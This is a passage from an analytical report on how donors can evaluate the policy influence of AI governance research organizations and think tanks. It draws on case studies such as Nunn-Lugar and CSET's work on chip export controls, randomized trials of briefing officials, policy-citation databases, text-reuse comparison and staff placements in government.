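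The study very likely helped the bill pass when it did. Soskis thought Nunn might have passed a similar law without it, but almost certainly later, so the study's main effect was probably to make the law pass sooner. Congress was days from its recess, and a bill that missed November would probably have had to wait until the new year, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. How much that delay would have mattered depends on what would have happened to the weapons in the meantime.

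### CSET and the chip export controls

A comparable claim in AI governance concerns the US export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. In its annual report, CSET (2023) claims a "critical role" in informing US efforts to manage the flow of semiconductor technology to China, but its specific claims are narrower.

By its own account, CSET was the first to highlight how important cutting-edge chips were for AI research and national security. It also mapped the supply chain and identified ways to limit China's access. This work "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" about controls on chipmaking equipment, which China would need to produce more chips itself. When the Biden administration moved to restrict advanced chips themselves, CSET "pivoted" to how the US could stop China from using the same chips through cloud services.

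CSET claims directly that it informed policy on equipment, but it describes its work after the October chip restrictions as a response to them. Crediting CSET with the controls as a whole goes further than these claims, so its influence on equipment controls and its influence on chip controls need to be tested separately.

| Link in the claimed chain | What CSET's account offers | What would test it |
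|---|---|---|
| CSET made relevant recommendations before the controls | Research that identified ways to limit China's access | Dated reports, compared with the controls |
| Officials used the research | Relationships with unnamed "key stakeholders" in Congress and the executive branch | Briefing records and officials' testimony |
| The research shaped the controls | A claim to have informed thinking on equipment | Successive drafts, and provisions that first appeared in CSET's work |
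| Without CSET, the controls would have come later or been different | No estimate | Evidence of what officials were already planning |

CSET appears to pass the first hoop test, because by its own account the supply-chain research came before the October restrictions, but this is weak support for its claim. The phrase "multiple administrations" allows a stricter test. If CSET informed the Trump administration as well as Biden's, its work must have reached officials between its opening in 2019 and January 2021. A dated briefing on equipment from that period would keep the claim plausible, and the absence of one from complete records would be strong evidence against it.

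A match between a report's recommendations and a policy is stronger evidence of influence when the recommendations are unusual. If a particular technical threshold appeared first in a CSET report and then in the rule, the match would be much harder to explain without CSET's influence than a shared general idea, such as China's dependence on foreign equipment. CSET's annual report also notes that Biden's executive order on outbound investment reflected some of the policies in a CSET report of February 2023. Without knowing how many other people had proposed those policies, an evaluator should treat the resemblance as weak evidence.

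Several rival explanations need testing. Officials may have acted on intelligence about China's military, or on advice from other researchers. CSET itself mentions that supply-chain disruptions had made semiconductors front-page news while policymakers were looking for something to do. Those disruptions may have made officials more receptive to CSET's research, in which case both mattered. If internal papers contained a detailed plan for equipment controls before officials met CSET, it would be doubtful that CSET shaped their basic design, although it could still have affected the details or the timing.

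The evidence in the Nunn-Lugar case includes a senator's testimony, an aide's account and the names of participants in the drafting. CSET's passage on export controls names no official and gives no date for a briefing. People who worked on the rule could supply these details, though any who had come from CSET would have an interest in the answer. CSET's account makes it plausible that the organization contributed to the debate on equipment controls, but a donor cannot use it to estimate how much later or weaker the controls would have been without that contribution. Even a clear link between CSET's research and the controls would not show whether the controls did more good than harm.

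### Chosen successes and interested witnesses

People study Nunn-Lugar because it succeeded. Open Philanthropy names it as an inspiration for its grants and accepts that it might never fund anything as impactful in AI governance. Soskis found that the sources on Nunn-Lugar answered basic questions about impact more fully than the sources on other cases he had encountered. A donor who treated it as typical would overestimate both how often research changes policy and how easy it is to prove that it did.

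Studying only successes also makes the evidence harder to weigh. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an evaluator needs to know how often the same evidence appears when research had no effect. For example, senators may attend just as many expert breakfasts before bills that fail. But nobody has much reason to document the failures. Few people write memoirs about a forgotten briefing, and a foundation is unlikely to publish a history of it.

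Those who describe a policy success often have an interest in it. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) states that the study "led to the development" of the Act. A 2004 Carnegie publication uses almost the same sentences but calls the study only "instrumental". Both accounts come from Carnegie, so they are not independent sources, and the later one makes a stronger claim. The MacArthur Foundation, which also supported research in the field, presents the program as a key example of work it helped to fund. The opening passage of an interview by Budjeryn instead credits leaders in Congress with putting the problem on the agenda.

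Siar notes that evaluators often need testimony from policymakers, in addition to counts of citations or briefings, to show how research had its effect. It helps to check the policymakers' recollections against documents from the time.

The choice of cases is easier to fix. An evaluator could pick them before knowing how they turned out, and follow an organization's recommendations whether or not officials adopted them. CSET published more than 50 reports in 2023, so tracing all of them would be expensive. A donor would still learn more about the usual result from a random sample of ten than from another study of a famous success.

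## What political science finds about think tank influence

A case study like the one on Nunn-Lugar starts from a policy that changed. Political scientists have also studied think tanks as a group, whether or not they succeeded. More recently, researchers have run experiments in which they randomly choose which officials hear about a piece of research.

### Interviews and surveys

*Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (Rich, 2004) argues that the influence of think tanks in American politics had not kept pace with their number, which had more than quadrupled since the 1970s. Rich drew on 135 in-depth interviews with people at think tanks and at the organizations that use or fund their work, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and studies of the debates over health care and telecommunications in the 1990s and the tax cut of 2001. He blames the open ideological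 leanings of many newer think tanks and their pursuit of publicity, which he says have made officials trust experts in general less. If he is right, a careful organization can lose influence because of how other organizations behave.

Timing also affects a think tank's influence. In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of the book, Rich describes the origins of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 1971 Paul Weyrich, who worked for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport program from the American Enterprise Institute, days after the Senate had voted on the program. The institute had held the analysis back to avoid influencing the vote. Congress had recently investigated the role of the institute's president in a presidential campaign, and the law barred nonprofits from political activity. Frustrated, Weyrich and his friend Edwin Feulner helped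 to form Heritage, which aimed from the start to inform decisions in Congress.

The analysis could not have affected that vote, however good it was. But R. Kent Weaver, in a review printed with Rich's book, notes that think tanks often lose credibility when they try to make their ideas more timely and visible.

Donald Abelson's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, first published in 2002 and later updated, covers the United States and Canada. According to the University of Western Ontario, where he taught, Abelson found that some think tanks had played an important role, but that headline counts were often a poor guide to their influence. Think tank directors claimed a great deal of influence for their own institutes. Many officials follow think tanks without being swayed by them. The Canadian embassy in Washington circulated a publication called *Think Tank Watch*. An official may read a report to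 learn what other people are thinking, so counting such readers measures attention rather than influence.

### Free-market think tanks in the US states

Interviews and surveys record what insiders believe about influence. *Think Tanks* (Leeson, Ryan and Williamson, 2012) instead compares US states on eight economic policies that free-market think tanks try to change, using panel data, which follow the same states over several years. It found little evidence that these think tanks were associated with more market-friendly policy. They were more strongly associated with citizens' attitudes to government and markets. Lobby groups, unlike think tanks, were associated with current policy, perhaps because the law allows them to lobby for changes directly. Leeson and his coauthors suggest that if think tanks affect economic policy at all, they may do so slowly, by spreading ideas.

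Neither association establishes causation. Suppose donors set up think tanks mainly in states where taxes are about to rise by 3%, while taxes elsewhere rise by 1%. If the think tanks hold the increase down to 1%, taxes will rise equally fast everywhere, and a researcher will find no correlation even though the think tanks succeeded. Donors might instead prefer states whose voters are already turning toward free markets. The presence of think tanks would then be correlated with free-market attitudes even if the think tanks had persuaded nobody.

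Following the same states over time controls for differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing political culture, but not for changes that both attract donors and affect policy. Comparing states also misses influence that crosses borders. If one state's think tank drafts a bill that ten other states copy, those ten appear to have changed policy without a think tank. This would be a serious problem in AI governance, where many organizations work nationally or internationally, leaving few unaffected governments to compare against.

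### Telling mayors about research

An experiment avoids most of these problems because donors and officials do not choose who receives the research. The observed adoption rate in the control group also provides an estimate of p₀, the chance that officials would have adopted the policy without the research.

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. At its 2016 convention for newly elected and reelected mayors, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described the letters, presented research on their effect, and handed out a short policy brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

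Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned municipal officials without knowing which group each municipality was in. They reached at least one person in 81% of municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% used reminders (the estimate of p₀), and attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

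The 10.3-point gain applies to mayors who attended. Across everyone invited, the gain was only about four points (10.3 × 0.379), because most did not attend. An organization measuring what its outreach achieves should use the smaller figure, because it also pays to invite the people who don't come.

Officials' beliefs changed along with policy. The session's main estimate was that the letters raise tax compliance by 12%. Officials in the control group were off by 7 points on average, and attending the session cut that error by a fifth. Tax officials who had not been at the convention also became more accurate, so the information seems to have spread within local government.

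In a separate experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities predicted the effect of an early childhood program on test scores, and many then saw the result of a real study. On average, they were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way toward it, though around a quarter did not change their estimates. They gave more weight to larger studies, but less than the difference in size seemed to justify.

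Mayors may have adopted the reminder letters simply because they learned that such letters exist, or because someone recommended them. The first explanation is less likely because a third of the control group already used reminder letters, but Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked just as well. They also warn that officials may respond differently to local think tanks than to a trusted association working with Harvard and Columbia.

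### Matching researchers with Congress

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) looked at the bills that members of Congress introduce, a step before adoption, because members cannot adopt a policy alone. They randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. For one group, a program called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked staff what they needed to know about child and family policy and then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other group received publicly available material based on research.

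About six months later, staff in the first group rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but not more valuable for making specific policy decisions or defending positions they already held. Crowley and colleagues also report that 23.3% more offices in this group introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research.

The trial's 23.3% figure compares the shares of offices that introduced a bill referring to research, not the number of bills. *Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (Social Science Space, 2024), by members of the trial team, instead says that the assigned legislators introduced "23% more bills" referring to research. It is also unclear whether 23.3% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced such a bill. If the groups were equal in size, a relative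 increase would mean shares of about 58% and 72%, a difference of roughly six offices. A difference in percentage points would mean shares of about 54% and 77%, a difference of roughly eleven offices.

A bill could count as using research just by calling for a study, and the trial did not test whether the bills were any better or whether they passed. The program also began with issues an office already cared about. AI governance research organizations often want officials to take up problems they have not asked about, which is probably harder.

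### When cities run the trials themselves

Officials often fail to act even on evidence they helped to produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) went back to the 67 city departments behind 73 randomized trials. Thirty US cities had run the trials from 2015 to 2019 with a national nudge unit, a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. In 27% of cases, the city had adopted a version it had tested.

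The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* reports that cities adopted 25% of the changes that seemed to make things worse, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of those with a significant positive result. Adoption rose from 17% for the smallest third of effects to 38% for the largest, but with so few trials the increase could be due to chance.

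The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent rather than created a new one. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because DellaVigna and colleagues saw the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They point to organizational inertia, since a change to an existing letter easily becomes part of the next year's routine. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

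The cities were not randomly assigned strong or weak evidence, so this part of the research is correlational. Still, it suggests that AI governance researchers should ask which existing procedure could incorporate their recommendation. Adding a question to a form that developers already submit takes officials much less work than setting up a new inspectorate.

### Emails to state legislators about AI

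*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the work of AI governance research organizations. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank and emailed the offices of every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 offices in total.

Each office received one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two framings of AI, one emphasizing technological competition and the other ethics. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's mistaken arrest because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information, with neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control emails gave background on the think tank and a link to its website.

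The researchers registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They measured whether recipients clicked on the links and whether they registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff put the second figure at 30% in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). They conclude only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well, regardless of party.

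All of these figures are relative increases. A 34% increase would mean 17 more offices in every thousand if 5% of the control group had engaged, but only three or four more if 1% had. Many legislators ignore such emails altogether. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46% of about 3,000 state legislators opened none of the five science emails they were sent in the summer of 2020.

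Stories have also attracted attention on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports five trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. The recipients were federal and state policymakers who had already shown interest in the subject, so they may have been easier to reach than the average state legislator is on AI.

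A click is little more than evidence of attention. It may have come from an aide, or from a legislator who already had firm views on facial recognition. The control emails also linked to a different kind of page, so some of the extra clicks may reflect curiosity about one story or fact sheet. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, wrote an AI bill or voted differently. In a later summary, they call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, which is a stronger claim than data on clicks and attendance can support.

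If a story brings as many officials to a webinar as expert information does, attendance is a poor way for evaluators to judge the research behind the event. A full briefing room may only mean that the organization chose a good story for the invitation.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff see the first pattern as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. An organization that used clicks to decide where to work would concentrate on well-staffed legislatures, where its counterfactual impact may be lowest because they could more easily have found the same information elsewhere.

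### From reminder letters to national AI policy

An official has to notice research, believe it and use it before it can affect a policy, and each of the four studies covers only part of this sequence.

| Study | Attention | Belief | Stated value or use of research | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | 37.9% of invited mayors attended | Error about the policy's effect fell by a fifth | Not measured | Up 10.3 points among mayors who attended |
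| Crowley and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Research rated 7% more valuable for understanding issues; more offices mentioned it in bills | Not measured |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 27% of trials |
| Schiff and Schiff | Up 28% with expert information, 34% with stories | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The only experiment about AI measured attention, not adoption. The best evidence on adoption comes from a cheap reform that a mayor can introduce alone, whereas a national AI law needs many votes. Suppose a bill will pass if at least six of ten undecided legislators support it, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The bill then has a 38% chance of passing. If a briefing raises one legislator's probability of support by ten points, about the effect in Brazil, the bill's chance rises by only 2.5 points. Briefing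 all ten, with the same effect on each, would raise it by about 26 points, to 63%.

Legislators influence one another, however, so an organization may gain more by reaching one whom others follow. For the experiment in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer met with about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and had briefings ready on 16 real bills. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed him, summarizes his work as finding that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change position. A single briefing could therefore influence several votes. On a bill that divides the parties, though, legislators may pay more attention to their leaders than to a well-informed colleague.

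Rules for frontier developers also face more opposition. They impose costs on large companies that can lobby against them, whereas reminder letters were not an obviously sensitive subject. The research is less conclusive too. Hjort and colleagues could tell mayors what had happened when other governments sent reminders, but nobody has run a randomized trial of a national audit law for AI. Officials therefore have to rely more on researchers' judgment and reputation, so the loss of trust that Rich describes would do more damage.

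AI politics has also changed since the emails of 2021. *Making AI Policy*, another Niskanen Center interview, features Chinnu Parinandi, who studied votes on 181 state AI bills and calls his results dated because they end in 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (corresponding author Daniel Schiff) examines whether AI policymaking, which looked bipartisan early on, will stay that way. The study, accepted for publication in September 2025, combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

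If AI becomes a partisan issue, research will compete with stronger pressures. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research center at New York University, reports that state legislators' agendas respond to national politicians and local constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. Experience with AI policy may also matter. Legislators in states new to it were more responsive in 2021, so the same emails would probably have less effect now that more states have passed AI laws.

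The experimental results probably apply best to technical details that one office can settle and few voters or lobbyists care about, such as how a regulator defines a reportable incident. These choices resemble the mayor's decision about reminder letters more than a vote in Congress does. An organization could test its own influence on them by briefing a random selection of interested offices first, then comparing what those offices do with what the others do before briefing the rest. It would need many offices or a large effect, since a ten-point gain was barely distinguishable from zero in the Brazilian experiment, even with 1,818 municipalities.

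## Citations in legislation and official documents

Evaluators can use citations to study research that is already in circulation, whereas a randomized trial has to begin before officials see the research. References stay in public documents, and software can count millions of them. Two people who use the same database in the same way will get the same count, but they may disagree about what it means.

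### How the Overton database works

Researchers who count policy citations often use Overton, a database launched in 2019. Its software collects public documents from the websites of governments, think tanks, charities and intergovernmental organizations such as the World Health Organization. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a June 2025 copy of the database, which held about 17.5 million documents. Of these, 85.7% came from governments, 8.0% from intergovernmental organizations and 6.0% from think tanks.

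Overton defines a policy document broadly, as anything written mainly for or by policymakers and published by a policy-focused source, including parliamentary transcripts, clinical guidelines and think tank reports. A "policy citation" may therefore be one think tank citing another. According to Murat and colleagues' figures, think tanks supplied about a quarter of the documents that cite scholarly work but only 6% of the database. A donor who wants to know whether governments use a grantee's research should ask for government citations alone.

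Overton's software searches each document for text that looks like a reference and picks out elements such as the title, source and year. It looks up scholarly works in Crossref, a registry of academic publications, and retrieves the DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles have. It tries to match policy documents to those already in Overton. The company would rather miss a true match than record a false one, so its counts tend to be too low. Think tank reports without a DOI are especially easy to miss, because the software can match them only if Overton already holds a copy.

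Many uses of research leave no reference for citation-tracking software to find. A statute usually has no bibliography, even if the ministry's background papers had a long one. Confidential memos never reach a public website. If a minister tells parliament that "researchers at Georgetown" favor outside audits, there is no title or year to look up. The software also works best on Western reference styles and often misses references in Japanese and Chinese documents, so an organization that advises the Japanese government will probably seem less influential than one that does the same work for the British government.

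Citation counts could be too high because Overton records where it found a document, and the host is not always the author. If a think tank cites its own reports in written evidence hosted on a parliament's website, those references could look like citations by the parliament.

### How often policy documents cite research

In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) matched more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019 with Overton's records up to June 2020 to find which ones policy documents had cited. The publications were all listed in the Web of Science, an index of academic literature. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them at least once.

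The share varied widely around this average. It was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. Older papers also had a higher share, with 6.5% for those from 2010 and 0.8% for those from 2019. An evaluator who compares a new paper on AI testing with an old one on labor markets will mostly be measuring differences in field and age. The 3.9% average is also not a benchmark for think tank reports, because the Web of Science covers academic publications.

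Murat and colleagues checked how many policy documents in Overton cited any scholarly work. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for intergovernmental organizations and 31.0% for think tanks. Officials may consult research less than think tanks do, or they may use it without citing it. Overton includes many routine government documents that nobody would expect to have references, so the 4.7% doesn't mean that officials ignore research in 95% of their decisions.

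Documents on politics and law, which are relevant to AI governance, are among the least likely to cite scholarship. They more often cite other policy documents. A legal research institute may therefore do better to look for citations of its reports than of its journal articles.

The share of documents in Overton with a scholarly reference fell from about 14.5% in June 2020 to 7.7% in June 2025. The database grew more than sixfold in those five years, and government documents, which seldom cite research, make up a growing share of its more recent material, so the decline isn't good evidence that policymakers lost interest in research.

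A few long documents contain most of the references. Szomszor and Adie (2022) found that 4.4% of the files in an earlier copy of the Overton database held 89% of all scholarly references. A simple count gives one entry in a bibliography of 500 items as much weight as the only reference in a two-page decision.

### Comparing citations with expert ratings

Szomszor and Adie also tested whether citation counts agree with expert judgments of impact. They used the 6,637 publicly available case studies from the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, in which universities described how their research had affected the world outside academia. Expert panels rated each case study from one star to four. The company that runs Overton funded the study, and Adie works there.

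The individual ratings are confidential, so Szomszor and Adie worked with totals for each university in each subject. They compared the share of case studies that received four stars with the share of the underlying papers that ranked among the most cited in policy documents for their field and year. The table gives the correlations when "most cited" meant the top 10%. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no linear relationship.

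| Subject | Correlation with four-star ratings | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.52 | Yes |
| Education | 0.46 | Yes |
| Computer science | 0.27 | Yes |
| Law | 0.16 | No |
| Politics and international studies | 0.07 | No |

Even in economics, citations account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings (0.52 squared). The results also depend on the threshold. In politics, the correlation rose to 0.26, just short of significance, when "most cited" meant the top 25%. Szomszor and Adie calculated nearly 90 correlations across 36 subjects, so chance alone would probably have produced four or five significant results. They found about two dozen, which suggests that some of the agreement is real.

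The weak results in law and politics are discouraging for AI governance, which draws heavily on both fields, but the test had two limitations. First, the panels rated every kind of impact, from new products to museum exhibitions. A search for phrases such as "policy influence" matched only 406 of the case studies, so citations may have had little to do with most of the impact the panels judged. Second, the panels relied on accounts written by the universities, which had a strong incentive to make their impact sound large.

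In a second test, Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's counts with what researchers had told UK funders about 67,702 grants. The correlation was 0.42 with all the policy outcomes researchers reported, but only 0.32 with the citations they reported. The second correlation should arguably have been higher, since Overton also counts citations. One possible reason is that researchers reported a citation for only 1.2% of the grants.

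### Think tanks as suppliers of research to government

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whom officials cite. It uses Overton to map citations among US policy documents from 1998 to September 2021, covering 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies. It classifies a document as "science-based" if it cites at least one scientific publication.

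Kim and colleagues examined 81,163 policy documents cited by government bodies. About 40% were science-based, and think tanks were the most common source of these, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organizations. Think tanks supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents cited in Congress. The documents that were not science-based came mainly from other parts of government.

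Kim and colleagues describe think tanks as the "dominant" suppliers of science-based policy knowledge, but they counted a report as science-based if it had at least one scientific reference. Their comparison also leaves out journal articles that officials cite directly. Think tanks may therefore be the leading source among the three kinds of institution compared without being the main way science reaches government.

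The list of think tanks is also broad. Alongside RAND and the Heritage Foundation, it includes the consulting firms Accenture and Boston Consulting Group, the older people's lobby AARP, the environmental charity WWF and the Gates Foundation. The Education Commission of the States appears both as a think tank and as a federal government body. Among organizations concerned with AI, the list includes the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy. It omits CSET, though it includes other university centers such as Harvard's Belfer Center. The finding covers a wide range of organizations outside government, in a period that ended when CSET was about two years old.

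Party control affects which think tanks Congress cites. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. In the Senate, only the difference for left-leaning think tanks was statistically significant. An organization's citation count could therefore rise or fall after an election even if its work stayed the same.

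Think tanks divide along similar lines in whom they cite. Left-leaning ones cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division grew over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited each other.

Part of the difference between left and right may come from how Kim and colleagues labeled the organizations. They used each organization's positions on bills in Congress, its membership of a conservative network and its mission statement. This method labeled the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute "non-ideological", though both are usually considered conservative. When the Heritage Foundation cites either one, the study doesn't count it as the right citing the right, so right-leaning think tanks may be more insular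 than they appear.

Documents that cited science were less ideologically divided. For a given think tank, the odds that a citation went to its own side were about 22% lower when both the citing and cited documents used science. Think tanks turned more to non-ideological organizations such as RAND, rather than citing their opponents more. Citing science may not be the cause, because less contentious topics may attract more scientific research.

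The pattern was also less consistent on the left, where it held in eight of 16 policy areas, though these contained about 80% of the citations. In some research fields, documents on war and conflict showed the opposite pattern, so scientific references may do less to bridge the divide when politicians treat AI as a military contest with China.

### What a citation can mean

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied who cites whom, not how the citing document presents the research. The same is true of the Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *University Policy Impact Census*, which uses Overton to count government citations of university research. It counts citations the same way whether they support, criticize or give context to a policy, and claims to measure use rather than influence.

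A citation of the think tank's report on outside audits, from the earlier example, could mean at least four things.

| Role of the citation | Example | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| It shaped the decision | The ministry adds an audit clause and gives the report as its reason | Earlier drafts without the clause, and an account from the official who added it |
| It supported a decision already made | The ministry cites the report in defense of a clause that it had already written | A draft containing the clause from before officials saw the report |
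| It supplied background | A committee uses the report's definition of an audit but takes no position on its advice | The passage around the footnote |
| It was there for criticism | A minority report cites the think tank's cost estimate and calls it far too low | The passage around the footnote |

Background and critical citations are usually easy to recognize. It is much harder to tell whether research shaped a decision or merely supported it, which is one reason a citation only doubled the odds of influence in the earlier Bayesian example.

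The categories are not ranked by influence. A background figure on how many developers skip safety tests could persuade a committee that it needs to act at all. Opponents may also criticize a report because it is persuading other people, in which case a database that counts the criticism as a success may be correct only by coincidence.

An evaluator can estimate how many of an organization's government citations plausibly shaped a decision by reading a random sample. Two readers should classify each sampled citation separately and report how often they agree. If an organization has 200 citations and three in a sample of 50 plausibly did so, a rough estimate for the whole set is 12. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be half or twice that.

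### Comparing the wording of documents

Evaluators use text-reuse methods to look for uncited influence. They compare an organization's recommendations, or its response to a public consultation, with the final text of a policy.

The simplest way to detect borrowed text is to break both documents into short overlapping sequences of words and count the sequences they share. Suppose a think tank writes that "developers should commission an annual independent audit of their safety tests", and the law has the same sentence with "shall" in place of "should". Each version contains seven five-word sequences, five of which appear in both. Alignment software finds long passages that match except for small insertions or changes, which is useful because lawyers often edit the text they borrow.

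Both methods miss paraphrases. If the law instead said "each year, an outside auditor must examine how developers test their models", it would share no five-word sequence with the recommendation. Newer software can find paraphrases by representing the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and looking for sentences whose numbers are close. But it also matches the law with the recommendations of every other organization that called for yearly audits, so it is worse than the other two methods at showing which organization may have influenced the law.

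Even when a law and a consultation response use identical wording, both may have taken it from a common source. If a ministry asks whether developers should "commission an annual independent audit", many respondents will repeat the phrase, and the law may repeat it too. Evaluators can reduce this problem by first removing language that appears in the ministry's own questions, earlier bills and published standards. They can then compare the consultation draft with the final version and focus on what changed.

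Imagine that 60 of 200 respondents asked for annual audits, but only one suggested that companies publish the results within 45 days. If both ideas first appear in the final version of the law, the deadline is much better evidence that officials used that respondent's advice. The respondent could still have taken the idea from a meeting with the officials drafting it, so the evaluator also needs to know who proposed the deadline first.

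The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 suits this kind of analysis because the White House invited public comments beforehand and received thousands. Suppose a think tank made 30 recommendations and finds 12 of them in the plan, a success rate of 40%. If the average respondent's rate was 35%, the think tank did only slightly better than average. To make the comparison fair, readers who don't know who wrote each recommendation should judge whether the plan adopted it.

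A much higher success rate could still mean the think tank was good at guessing what the administration wanted. An evaluator could check for this by excluding recommendations that matched the administration's earlier speeches and executive orders. CSET's comment that parts of the plan were promising in light of its earlier advice would need the same check.

### If citations became a target

Tying grants to policy citations could discourage work that influences policy but cannot be cited. For example, a think tank lawyer with a free month could write either a confidential memo for the official drafting an audit clause or three general introductions to AI auditing. The memo might improve the law, but only the introductions could be cited. They might be cited dozens of times, because people writing official reports often need sources for their opening pages.

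The easiest response to being judged by citation counts would be to publish more. Kim and colleagues found that each additional thousand documents from a think tank was associated with about 19% more citations from other think tanks, after adjusting for its age, revenue, location, ideology and use of science. A manager under pressure might well try publishing more, though this association does not prove that doing so causes more citations. The manager could also split one report into five, or agree with friendly organizations to cite each other.

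A target based on citations would also change which formats and subjects researchers choose. Among the publications Fang and colleagues studied, policy documents had cited about 8% of review articles but only 0.4% of conference papers. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so such a target would push researchers toward summarizing old findings instead of developing new tests for AI models. It would also favor subjects that already interest officials over risks they have not yet considered.

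A citation target would reward organizations for persuading people who already agree with them. Congressional committees tend to cite think tanks on their own side, so the easiest citations to get would probably come from political allies. These citations may have the least counterfactual impact, because an ally looking for support can often find another report that makes the same point.

Comparing each paper only with others from the same field and year would remove some of the bias, but it requires enough papers for a fair comparison. Szomszor and Adie looked for at least 250 cited papers in each combination of specialty and year, but only 27.5% of the combinations in computer science had that many. The adjustment would also not capture influence through confidential memos.

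The Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative warns against using its own figures alone for high-stakes decisions. A donor could instead draw 20 government citations at random and ask the organization being assessed for each one's surrounding passage and any drafting history. Hundreds of trivial references would then hurt the organization, because the sample would be likely to include more of them.

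## Former staff and fellows in government

Researchers who join a government can influence policy without anyone citing their former employer. Many organizations therefore also count placements, the government posts that their current or former staff and fellows take. A list of placements doesn't show whether these people improved policy.

### Routes into government

The simplest route is an ordinary job. The person resigns from the think tank and joins the government's payroll.

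A US agency can also temporarily borrow someone from a university or nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). That institution usually remains the employer and keeps paying the salary, which the agency sometimes reimburses. There is no reliable count of the people who work in government on these terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that the federal personnel office lacked complete and accurate data.

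Fellowships such as Horizon's, in which a nonprofit pays people to work in a host office, overlap with both of these routes. An agency can take on a fellow under the IPA, and a host can later hire a fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee hired a Horizon fellow it had hosted, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023).

In Britain, academics can join a government department through a secondment or a fellowship. The government's *Directory of exchange schemes from academia to policy* includes one-year British Academy fellowships for researchers in the humanities and social sciences. The European Commission takes on "seconded national experts", but most are civil servants whose home governments keep paying them, so think tanks can rarely use this route.

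### The argument for placements

A donor who pays for placements assumes that the program caused the person to enter government and that the person did better than whoever would otherwise have held the post. The donor also assumes that the post gave the person real discretion and that the person used it in line with what they had learned from the organization.

All four conditions have to hold for the same person. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of a program's 100 alumni work in policy, and 30 of them work in government because of the program. Of those 30, 15 do better than the person who would likely have held the job otherwise, 5 of the 15 have real discretion, and 4 of the 5 use it as the organization hoped. The program could truthfully report 90 alumni in policy, though only four meet every condition. It might still be a very good program, since one senior official can matter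 more than the other 99 alumni together. But a donor would learn more from looking closely at a few careers than from the total number of alumni in policy.

### Entering government

The best evidence on whether fellowships bring people into government comes from outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study from Harvard's People Lab, followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four US programs, including the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. The comparison group was the finalists, who had reached the last stage of selection but received no offer or found no placement.

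The researchers used job histories from public professional profiles to compare how each group's employment changed over time. Like the comparison of US states, this method, called difference-in-differences, controls only for differences between groups that stay constant.

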